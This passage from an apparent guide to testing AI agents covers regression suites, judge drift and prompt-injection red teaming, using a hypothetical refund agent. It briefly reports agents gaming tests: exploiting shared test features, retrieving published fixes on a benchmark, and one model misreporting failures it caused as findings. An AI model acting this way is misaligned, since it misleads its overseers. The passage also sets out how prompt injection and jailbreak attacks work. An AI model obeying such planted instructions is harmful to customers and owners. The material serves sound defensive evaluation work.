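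These results show that the mechanism works on small examples. Each agent had three steps and a simulated model, and the same people wrote the incidents, the fixes and the tests. Chronicle raises an error if the new code reaches a replayed boundary more or fewer times than in the recording, but not if only the order of the calls changes. It also can't reproduce a boundary whose result depends on something outside the recorded input, such as the time.

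Replay cannot show how a new model would have acted, because it always returns the saved request that the old model made under the old instructions. If the shop runs the new model live, the model may look up a different order or ask the customer a question, and the recording contains no answer to either. Chronicle matches calls by name and position, so it could return the old order's details for the new lookup. Replay is best for testing changes to tools, guards and other ordinary code, while a new model or new instructions need fresh trials in a working test environment.

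### How tasks go out of date

A regression suite can become wrong even if nobody edits it. The kettle in the shop's first task arrived 11 days before the trial. If the test database stores a fixed delivery date but the agent is given today's date, the delivery will be 31 days old in another 20 days. The agent should then refuse the refund, but the grader will still check for a $38 refund. The shop can prevent this by giving the agent a fixed date or by setting the delivery date to 11 days before each trial.

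Terminal-Bench 2.1, released in May 2026, repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Nine relied on something on the internet that had changed, eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach, and others had instructions that didn't match their tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents but that the ranking stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.958. The repairs to τ-bench, by contrast, moved GPT-5 from last place to first among three models, so a team can't assume that faulty tasks affect all agents equally.

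Tasks on live websites are especially fragile. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of sampled tasks from Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, expired within a year. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes how KNOWS, a benchmark of web research, will be maintained. Its developers have committed to regularly checking 23 web addresses and 20 tasks whose answers came from websites. They will check these manually until automatic checks have proved accurate.

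The shop can replay its reference solutions every night to find missing files or broken tools. The replay would reveal that the kettle is past the thirty-day refund limit only if the refund tool enforces that limit.

### When the judge model changes

An update to an LLM judge can change scores even when the agent stays the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than the old one. The new Gemma model was stricter on a small test set, but the difference was much smaller and uncertain on the larger pool. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each one.

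Zhang and Yang recommend scoring a small, varied set of examples with both judges before switching, which takes about 200 calls. The remedy depends on the result:

- If the new judge's scores are higher or lower but the order is intact, calibrate them against the old ones.
- If the order has changed, rescore the old work with the new judge or keep the old judge.
- If most of the scores are the same, don't use the new judge.

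The small set can underestimate the change. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two judges fell on different sides of the cut-off for 12.5% of the small set and 33% of the larger pool. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay scoring and found that the old and new judges were not equivalent in any of them. Claude Sonnet's strictness moved one way from version 4 to 4.5 and about three times as far the other way from 4.5 to 4.6. Neither study tested judges on agent transcripts, and the Mistral problem did not occur when the same model reviewed code. The shop therefore has to check its own judge on its own cases.

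Before replacing the judge, a team can run the new judge on transcripts that people have already labelled. It then has to regrade the saved trials, as with any change of grader.

### Tuning the agent to the suite

A suite can also become less useful when developers use it to guide their work. If they adjust the instructions after every failure, the agent may learn to handle those tasks without getting better at similar ones. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let a program repeatedly revise an agent's harness using some of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, then tested the revised harness on other tasks from the same benchmark. The improvements carried over only to a limited extent. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with GEPA, a program that rewrites instructions. Rewrites that improved results on one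 set of tasks helped little on new tasks or made results worse.

The usual protection is a *held-out set*, tasks that nobody uses to improve the agent. The shop could hide 20 tasks from its developers and run them only before a release. Once the developers read a failed transcript and fix the problem, that task belongs in the ordinary suite, and someone should write a replacement. With only 20 tasks, the shop can detect only a large difference between the two sets, so it may need to combine results from several releases.

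*Bad Genius* (2026) points out a weakness of this method. If all tasks share a feature of the test, an agent can exploit it on held-out tasks too. For example, if every simulated customer has only one order, an agent that always refunds the latest order will pass the held-out refund tasks, then refund the wrong item for a customer with two orders. The shop should therefore vary these shared features as well as the tasks.

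### Retire and repair tasks

Tasks that every agent passes are a problem mainly for capability evaluations. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, found that older ones tend to be worse at separating the best models. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed tasks that all the latest models solved five times out of five. In a regression suite, consistent passes are no reason to delete a task. The shop should keep its test for double payments even if no version ever fails it, but it could drop some near-identical kettle refund tests or run them less often.

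A task is worth repairing if the rule it tests still applies. The shop can retire it if the rule is gone, another task covers the same behaviour, or nobody can make it work reliably. Repeated failure by the agent is not enough reason to retire a task. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) describes how different teams handled outdated tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites. One excluded 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. Another made tasks easier, for example by accepting a 4.5-star cookie recipe where the original required five stars. To avoid such choices, the shop should record a reason for every change and have the change approved by someone who doesn't know which version of the agent it favours.

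### Keep scores comparable

Terminal-Bench now uses three-part version numbers that show what to do with old results:

| Part that increases | What changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First | Tasks, data, tools or the agent's time and computing power | Run the trials again |
| Second | Graders | Regrade the saved trials |
| Third | Documentation and other details that don't affect results | Reuse them |

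If the shop only removes tasks from the suite, it can recalculate earlier scores from saved results without running any new trials. *Emergence WebVoyager* recommends updating all earlier scores this way. The shop should also archive each version of the suite so that it can still interpret and reproduce old results.

Suppose the shop replaces its 60-task suite with one of 70 tasks, of which 50 are unchanged. Version A scored 98% on the old suite, and a later version C scores 93% on the new one. This doesn't show that C is worse, because the new tasks may be harder. The best way to compare them is to run both versions on all 70 tasks. If the provider has withdrawn version A's model, the shop can compare the saved results for A with those for C on the 50 shared tasks, provided that the graders and test environment haven't changed.

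Larger benchmarks can use tasks shared across periods to estimate scores on a common scale. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) fits a separate statistical model to each period's results, then adjusts the scales so that the shared tasks line up. The method allows individual tasks to become easier or harder, as long as the shared set as a whole stays equally hard. If developers have tuned their agents to the shared tasks, the whole set becomes easier, and the adjustment will make the new tasks look harder than they are.

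## Test the agent against deliberate attack

A regression suite can include attacks that worked before, but the next attacker may try something new. For an agent that reads text from strangers, the main risk is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in content it reads. The model receives its own instructions, the customer's request and the results of its tool calls as one long text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that only special markers separate these parts and that the model processes them all in the same way. The model may therefore follow an instruction in an email as if the agent's owner had written it.

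Prompt injection is *direct* when the attacker is the user, and *indirect* when the attacker leaves instructions in a web page, an email or a record that the agent opens while working for someone else. The refund agent faces both. A dishonest customer can write to it, and an outsider may be able to add a note to an order that the agent later opens for an honest customer.

The agent can refuse the dishonest customer. But if it also turns away the honest one because of the note, the attacker has blocked a legitimate refund. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires an agent to reject the injected task and still complete the user's own.

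### The attacker's goal, access and budget

A *threat model* describes the attacker that the test is meant to represent. It starts with the attacker's goal, which should be an event that a program can check. For example, a program can check the database for "send a refund to a card that did not pay for the order", but "misuse the refund system" is too vague to check.

The next choice is the attacker's access, meaning what the attacker can write, see and know. Hofer and colleagues separate access to the model from knowledge of the situation. An attacker may have the model's internal weights or may only be able to send it text and read the replies. The attacker may also know exactly what the user will ask, or only what kind of work the agent does. The shop might assume an outsider who can write one order note, has no access to the weights and knows that the agent handles refunds.

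The attacker's budget of attempts, time and tools can change the result as much as the choice of agent does, so an attack success rate reflects a particular attacker as well as the agent. When Hofer and colleagues used language models to write injections against an agent built on GPT-5, attacks meant to work across many tasks succeeded 0.4% of the time with GPT-5-mini as the attacker and 4.7% with GPT-5. For attacks tailored to a single task, the rates were 2.8% and 4.5%.

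The team also has to decide how to score an attack that other software stops. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which Beam runs a vending business in an office cafeteria. Spending caps and human approval of bank transfers limit what Beam can do, so the evaluators record the actions it attempts as well as the results. The shop should do the same. If its refund tool rejects a second payment, no money is lost, but the agent still tried to make that payment and might find another way to make it.

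### Fixed attacks, adaptive attackers and people

A *static attack* is a fixed text written before the test. It takes few resources to run and is identical for every version of the agent, so it suits a regression suite. An *adaptive attack* changes in response to what the agent does. Usually a program sends an injection, checks the result and tries a revised version, repeating this until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. Human red teamers also adapt, and they can think of approaches that nobody programmed, but they are expensive and each exercise is different.

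The shop can start with static attacks, so that it doesn't pay people to find faults it could have found with an old list of attacks. If the agent withstands those, the team moves on to a program that adapts its attacks to the agent's responses, and then to human attackers.

Each fix needs a new round of adaptive attacks, because an agent can learn to resist known attacks without getting better at resisting new ones. He et al. added attacks from an adaptive program to the training data of a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model got better at resisting attacks like those in its training data, but the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The program had kept producing variations on two ideas that worked, so the training examples were less varied than one would expect from their number.

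### Run the same tasks without the attack

A prompt injection test needs to measure the attack success rate, the share of users' tasks the agent completes under attack, and the share of the same tasks it completes when nobody is attacking. The attack success rate is not enough on its own, because an agent that does nothing is immune to prompt injection.

Suppose each of the shop's 200 attack attempts used a different scenario, with an honest customer's request and a malicious note on the order. Version B's results might be:

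| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent handles the customer's request correctly | 158 | 6 |
| Agent does not | 34 | 2 |

The attack success rate is 4%, and the agent handles 164 requests correctly, or 82%. If it handles 180 of the same 200 requests correctly without the notes, the attacks lower its success rate on ordinary requests by eight percentage points. In many of these additional failures, the customer lost out even though the attacker gained nothing. The six cases in the top right corner are also worrying, because the customer got the right refund and has no reason to complain about the other payment.

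Measuring only attack success can hide a defence's harm to ordinary task performance. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on attack examples, the success rate of one adaptive attack fell from 57.5% to 40.0%, but the share of clean tasks the model completed also fell, from 61.9% to 49.5%. A version also trained to reason about whether each action served the user's task did better on both measures, with 27.5% attack success and 54.6% of clean tasks completed, though it still completed fewer clean tasks than the original model.

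Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this paired design on a larger scale in *INFUSE*, a benchmark of 40 tasks for command-line agents. They attacked 19 models and also ran 18 of them on the same tasks without attacks. On a set of cases where attacks often succeeded, adding protective instructions cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. The instructions' effect on ordinary work varied by model, so a team has to measure it on its own agent. The benchmark's absolute rates apply only to the simple harness used in its main tests.

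### How far static tests understate the risk

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

He and colleagues measured the gap between static and adaptive attacks on agents with AgentDojo, a public test in which agents handle jobs such as email and banking. They tried seven defences on two small models and recorded the most successful attack of each kind against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of these attacks was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive rate was 11.5 points higher than the static rate, and the average difference across the two models was 15.8 points.

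Part of this gap comes from the choice of cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but adaptive attacks are expensive, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases they had chosen for being vulnerable. Static attacks would probably also have succeeded more often on those 40. The paper's own defence kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10%, but that figure also comes from 40 cases per model.

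An adaptive attacker also gets more attempts than a static one, so some of its advantage may be simple persistence. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) separated the two effects in *AgentRedBench*, a test of agents that use workplace software such as email and customer databases. They ran three kinds of attack on the same 96 scenarios:

| Attack | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 55.2% |
| The same text up to three times | 68.8% |
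| Up to three attempts, revised after each failure | 77.1% |

Repeating the same text added almost 14 points, and revising it added about eight more. The 95% interval for the gain from revising runs from −4 to +21 points, so revising may have contributed nothing in this experiment. The attacker also had only two chances to revise, and so had little opportunity to learn.

The main test ran eight models through 215 scenarios, with up to five attack attempts at each. Attack success rates ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. Successful attacks took 1.67 attempts on average, with model averages ranging from 1.07 for Gemini 3 Flash to 2.41 for GPT-5.4. Of the 1,017 successes, 64.8% came on the first attempt and 82.0% within two.

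These counts make attacking look easier than it is, because they leave out every scenario that withstood all five attempts. If one scenario breaks on the first attempt and another would have taken 50, the average is one attempt. The scenarios were also easier to attack than a random sample, since Dingeto and Leeney kept only those where an attack had at least partly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 during development. They say the absolute rates are therefore upper bounds, and they rely on how the models rank instead.

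The paper also introduces a guard, a small program that screens tool results before the agent reads them. It cut attack success by 75 to 77 points on three models. But the test was static, replaying the same attack texts with the guard switched on. It doesn't show what would happen if an attacker noticed the guard and wrote new texts to get past it.

### Why a rate needs a number of attempts

Version B's 4% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

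chance of a break = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For 4% and 25 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.96²⁵, or 64%. The same agent can therefore have an attack success rate of 4% or 64%, depending on the number of attempts, and readers can't interpret the rate if a report leaves that number out. The 4% is an estimate from 200 attempts, with a 95% interval from 2.0% to 7.7%, so the rate for 25 attempts could be from about 40% to 86%.

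The formula also assumes that all scenarios are equally weak. If some are weaker than others, an attacker who keeps trying the same scenario will, on average, succeed less often than the formula predicts. The next table shows the share of scenarios that break within a given number of attempts. The average chance of success per attempt is 4% in every row.

| How the weakness is spread | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
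|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario breaks 4% of the time | 4% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| Half break 8% of the time, the rest never | 4% | 17% | 44% | 50% |
| One in ten breaks 40% of the time, the rest never | 4% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| One in 25 always breaks, the rest never | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The shop made one attempt per scenario, so its data fit all four rows equally well. It has to attack each scenario several times to tell the rows apart.

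Real results are far from the first row. In the experiment with 96 scenarios, each attempt had a 55.2% chance of success. If all the scenarios had been equally weak, three attempts would have broken 91% of them, but replaying the same text broke 68.8%. Hofer and colleagues made four attacks for each of 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and ran each attack six times. Against GPT-5, about 4.6% of runs succeeded. If all the combinations had been equally weak, 24 runs would have broken roughly two thirds of them. The tailored attacks broke about 14% and the general ones 30%, although the two methods had almost the same success rate per run.

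The last row of the table is no more reassuring than the others if the attacker doesn't care which order gets the false refund, because they can try a different one each time. Over 25 randomly chosen scenarios, the chance of at least one success is 64% in every row. Once the attacker finds a scenario where the attack always works, they can reuse it until somebody notices. The lower figures apply only to an attacker who needs one particular target, such as a certain customer's account.

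Attempts may not be independent either. An agent that rejects a text once may reject it every time, so repeating it may achieve little. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. If the chance of success starts at 4% and rises by one point after every failed attempt, the attacker has a 99% chance of succeeding within 25 attempts.

The right number of attempts depends on how the shop runs its service. If it blocks an account after five suspicious requests, the attack success rate within five attempts is the most relevant for a customer with one account. Someone who can open a hundred accounts has 500 attempts. The shop should report the chance of success per attempt, the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded at least once, and the number of attempts at each scenario.

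### Gray Swan's competition

Gray Swan ran a public competition to test indirect prompt injection with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. They made 271,588 different attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

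An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and left no sign of it in its final reply. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and an LLM judge checked the reply. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants could not deliberately pick a model with a weak reputation.

Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of about 19,600 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or 35%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Successful attacks on every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, so the attackers had not run out of ideas when the competition ended.

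Successful attacks on Opus 4.5 were concentrated in a minority of scenarios. If participants had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios. But participants could choose which scenarios to attack, so some may have remained unbroken because few people tried them.

Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers often lack this information, so the rates don't predict how often criminals will succeed. The bound doesn't cover attacks that unfold over several turns, which the competition excluded. The organisers also turned off the filters that some companies place around their models, and most models ran without extended reasoning. The models are about a year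 old, so the ranking is no longer current.

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5. So a team that builds its static tests from attacks on weak models could measure a zero attack success rate for an agent that skilled people can break. Many attacks also failed when replayed against the model they had originally beaten, so rerunning a successful attack should help the team estimate how often it works.

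### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. *Conceptual coherence* means that the rates estimate quantities it makes sense to compare. *Measurement validity* means that each rate measures its quantity accurately. Even when both conditions hold, the team still needs enough trials to rule out luck.

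Their main examples are *jailbreaks*, in which a user tries to make a chat model answer a request it should refuse. One earlier study compared two ways of attacking Llama 2 and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For each request, the first method generated 392 replies and submitted the most promising one for judging, while the second generated only one. Even if each reply has just a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. The comparison therefore couldn't show which method was better.

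Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition alone works. They sent Llama 2 each original request 50 times, unchanged, at a setting that made its replies more random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 elaborate attacks on the same model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it suggests that any new attack should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

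In Gray Swan's data, the attack success rate depends heavily on which attempts are counted and what counts as success. Participants could see the agent's reply to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The overall success rate was 3.2% across all attempts, but 12.8% across the 67,634 submissions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its official rate was 8.5% because many of its replies revealed the attack. The shop would care about the 16%, since a false refund costs the same whether or not the agent mentions it.

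An attack test is valid only if its test cases are real attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found that it included tips for using adult dating apps. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the set without any attack, partly because some requests were harmless. Only one of ten requests about political activities clearly broke the policy that the set was meant to test. For the shop, the equivalent mistake would be to count a refund that the policy allows as a successful attack.

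The shop still has no attack success rate for version A. Replaying only the eight attacks that succeeded against B would favour A, because those attacks were chosen because they worked on B. For the static part of the comparison, the shop should run all 200 original attacks on both versions, provided that nobody wrote them with one version in mind. For the adaptive part, the attacker should start afresh on each version with the same access, number of attempts and time.

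### How a judge can reverse a ranking

Suppose attacks on two systems each succeed half the time. A judge that gives the right verdict on 80% of the replies from each system can still report attack success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, as Chouldechova and colleagues show. This can happen with any grader whose false-positive and false-negative rates differ between agents. In this example, the judge recognises 76% of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes. On the second system, it recognises 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones.

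False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed, because the judge then has many more failed attacks to misclassify. Suppose the true attack success rate is 5% for version A and 4% for version B, and the judge detects 90% of the successes on both. It also wrongly counts as successes 1% of the failed attacks on A and 3% of those on B, perhaps because B repeats the attacker's request when it refuses. The judge then reports success rates of 5.5% for A and 6.5% for B, so the shop keeps A even though it is easier to attack.

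In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues found much larger reversals. They tried eight attacks on three chat models with 50 forbidden requests and scored the replies in three ways. The simplest counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The second used a trained classifier, and the third used an LLM judge to assess whether the reply was specific and convincing.

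One attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under the first method and ranked first of the eight. Under the LLM judge, it succeeded in four (2.7%) and ranked last. A review of 50 of the replies explains much of the difference. In 31 of them, the model only restated the request, without refusing it or providing anything harmful, so there was no refusal phrase to find.

No method was consistently the strictest. The classifier gave this attack a success rate of 62.7%, far higher than the LLM judge did, but it found no successes for another attack, while the LLM judge found them in 37.3% of cases. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. To find out, the study would have needed replies that people had labelled independently, which it didn't have.

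The ranking of two attacks on one model also reversed when the researchers allowed each attack at most five replies per request. The first attack had led by 32 points, but under the limit it trailed by 50. The researchers had also changed how the first attack searched, so the limit may explain only part of the reversal. When they sent Llama 2 each unchanged request once, the LLM judge counted no successes. After 100 tries at each request, the judge counted at least one success for half of the requests, and the refusal-phrase method counted at least one for every request.

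These tests used small, mostly old chat models, and the researchers didn't test the differences for statistical significance. Attacks on agents are often easier to judge, because a program can check whether the money moved, but an LLM judge can still get them wrong. Hofer and colleagues used one to guide their attacks and compared its verdicts with AgentDojo's programmed checks. The judge missed no successful attacks, but only 52.3% of the successes it reported against Qwen3-4B were real, and only 29.4% of those against GPT-5. Using the judge for the final scores would have nearly doubled the reported attack success rate for Qwen3-4B and more than tripled it for GPT-5.

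The shop can use its database grader to check whether a false refund occurred. For attacks that leave no database record, such as getting the agent to reveal a customer's address in a message, it needs a judge that people have checked separately on each version.

### When nobody breaks the agent

A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming as an "existence proof". If no attack succeeds, that is much weaker evidence that the agent is secure, since the attackers may have lacked time, skill or the right idea.

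Suppose the shop fixes version B's faults and a new round of 200 attempts produces no successes. By the rule of three, a success rate of up to about 1.5% per attempt is still plausible. At that rate, an attacker would have a 31% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. If the 200 attempts were ten at each of 20 scenarios, the team has evidence from only 20 situations, and the agent could still fail within ten attempts in up to about 14% of similar scenarios. These calculations apply only to attempts like those in the test, not to a more skilled attacker or a new type of attack.

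The team should also make sure that each trial exposed the agent to an attack. Language models asked to write attacks sometimes refuse. In one of Hofer and colleagues' experiments, about 47% of the attack searches ended with an empty text or a refusal, and changing the attacker's instructions reduced this to 23%. In a pilot for *AgentRedBench*, the agent never read the malicious text in about two of the 15 scenarios that needed a second attempt. If the agent never opens the order note, the trial doesn't show that it can resist the attack, so the shop should count such trials separately.

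The shop can check its attacks by running them against an agent known to be vulnerable, such as the version of B from before the fixes. If they fail there too, they were too weak to show anything about the new version. The competition had such a check built in. Participants failed to break Opus 4.5 in 24 scenarios, but they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, so the 24 were not impossible. The shop should also run the ordinary tasks again, since an agent may withstand an attack only because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions.

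Adding attackers may reveal more than adding attempts, because people differ so much in skill. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the competition's results, and a test by four employees may include nobody like them. The sentence "The agent passed red teaming" omits who attacked the agent and how many attempts they made. The shop could write instead that four testers spent two days on 20 scenarios and made 200 attempts, that they could write order notes but not read the agent's instructions, and that none of them obtained a false refund.

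## Find out why the results disagree

The shop now has three results for version B. It scored higher than version A on the hard tasks, it failed three tasks that A normally passes, and eight of 200 attacks on it succeeded. These results can all be correct, because the tests covered different situations. But sometimes two tests of the same ability disagree, or an agent does well in tests and badly with customers. The team then has to find out whether one of the results is wrong.

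### A diagnostic order

Seven causes explain most disagreements, and each has its own check. The table starts with the cheapest:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Different summaries | Recalculate both scores from the saved trials with the same formula |
| Different tasks | Compare scores on the tasks that both tests share |
| Grader error | Grade both sets of saved trials with one grader, and have people read the trials where the verdicts change |
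| Cheating | Search the transcripts for shortcuts, then rerun those tasks with the shortcuts removed |
| Noise | Run the same agent twice and see whether its own scores differ as much |
| Different harness or resources | Change one part of the setup at a time |
| Test recognition | Change the signs that the situation is a test, and leave the task alone |

The first three checks come early because they need only saved trials and because new runs can't fix a bad grader. The noise check comes before the last two because those compare scores from different setups, and the team first has to know how much a score varies when the setup stays the same. On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found differences of up to six points between runs of the same agent.

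A gap between results can have several causes, so a team should keep looking after it finds the first. Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, for example, rose partly because the grading was corrected and partly because a new harness was used. Cheating can also explain only part of a gap. Cursor, which makes a programming agent, found that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved a published fix in 63% of its successful software repairs on one benchmark, but blocking access to those fixes lowered its score only from 87.1% to 73.0%.

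If the results disagree because of grader errors or undetected cheating, at least one score is wrong. If the cause is noise, both scores may be sound but too imprecise to rank the agents. If the scores summarize results differently or come from different tasks, both can be right, and the team has to choose the one that matters for its decision. If the harness or resources differ, a score may be wrong or both may be right.

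### Two correct scores for one agent

AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, gives agents office projects that would take several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts to work from. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the grading criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. An agent can meet most criteria and still rarely meet all of them on the same task. For example, if a task has 20 criteria and an agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it meets all 20 only 12% of the time.

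The share of criteria met is useful to a developer who wants to know whether the agent is improving, but someone who plans to send the agent's work to a client without checking it needs the 3% figure. An average, a pass^k score and a worst case also serve different purposes. They can all be calculated from the same runs, and more testing won't make them match.

A difference in tasks can reverse a ranking even when both teams use the same summary. Version B's first results were 76% on hard tasks and 95% on the regression suite, compared with 70% and a baseline of 98% for version A. Taken at face value, they give these overall scores:

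| Share of hard requests | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.0% | 85.5% |
| 33% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 95.2% | 93.1% |

B leads if more than a third of the requests are hard, and A leads if fewer are. To check for this, the team scores each kind of request separately and weights the scores by how often customers make that kind. Some rankings also change between short tasks and long ones.

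Sometimes two teams run different tasks under the same benchmark name. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of problems with the test infrastructure. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could correspond to anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on the results for the other 23.

### Epoch AI's study of real work

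Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, publishes an index that combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on it. In November 2026, Epoch tested six models, including these two, on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, and that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

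The index and the hand grading measure different work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a report on an earlier round, describes the grading method. The tasks include designing graphics and planning research, and the model has to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Its score is the share of items it meets on the rubric Epoch would use for a person. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

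A score of 65% doesn't mean an employee could hand over 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues say that all the work with such scores would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. They also warn that models may be meeting the easier rubric items. Epoch had removed a chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Removing a solved task lowers the average even though the model is no worse.

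The index also hides differences between kinds of work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall on an earlier version of the comparison, but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The two models tied at 65% in Epoch's October round of real work. A company could therefore get three different answers when choosing a model for programming, mathematics or Epoch's kind of research.

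The 17-point gap is good evidence for Epoch's own choice of model but weaker evidence for other employers, because the tasks and the standard come from one organisation. The real-work study differs from the index in its tasks, its graders and how it summarises results, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Epoch could narrow down the cause by having its staff grade some of the benchmark work by hand, or by writing programs to grade some of the office work.

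### The same model in a different setup

A new harness can change a score more than a new model does. In the CASPER study, one software-repair agent gained almost 25 points when tool calls replaced text commands. If version B has both a new model and a new harness, the shop should also test the new model in the old harness and the old model in the new one. If the old model in the new harness scores as well as B, the shop may not need the new model.

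The computer that runs the test can also affect the results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran the same Claude model, harness and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six resource settings. The benchmark recommends how much memory and processing power each task should have. Under the strictest setting, the system stopped any trial that exceeded this amount, even briefly, while the loosest setting had no limit.

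| Resource limit | Trials stopped by infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra memory mainly prevented crashes, up to three times the recommended amount. The success rate hardly changed because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, success rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the agent was using the extra resources to solve tasks it could not solve before. For example, on a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some LLMs first install a large set of data-analysis packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory.

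If a trial crashes because of a brief spike in memory, the test is at fault. But a strict memory limit that the agent's owner will also impose in real use is a legitimate part of the task, and an agent that needs more should fail. Anthropic recommends setting two figures for each task, a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops the trial. The gap between them should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but not so wide that it raises the score.

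The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 tasks with ten trials each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads of less than three points on public leaderboards unless the setups are known to match. This rule of thumb is based on Anthropic's own models and two benchmarks, and a larger lead can still come from differences in setup.

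Time limits can also change results, but Anthropic gives no figure for their effect. It has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it hasn't measured this either. The shop can guard against this by alternating trials of A and B. If it ran A in the morning and B in the evening, slower servers in the evening could make B look like the worse agent.

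### Low attack success can mean low ability

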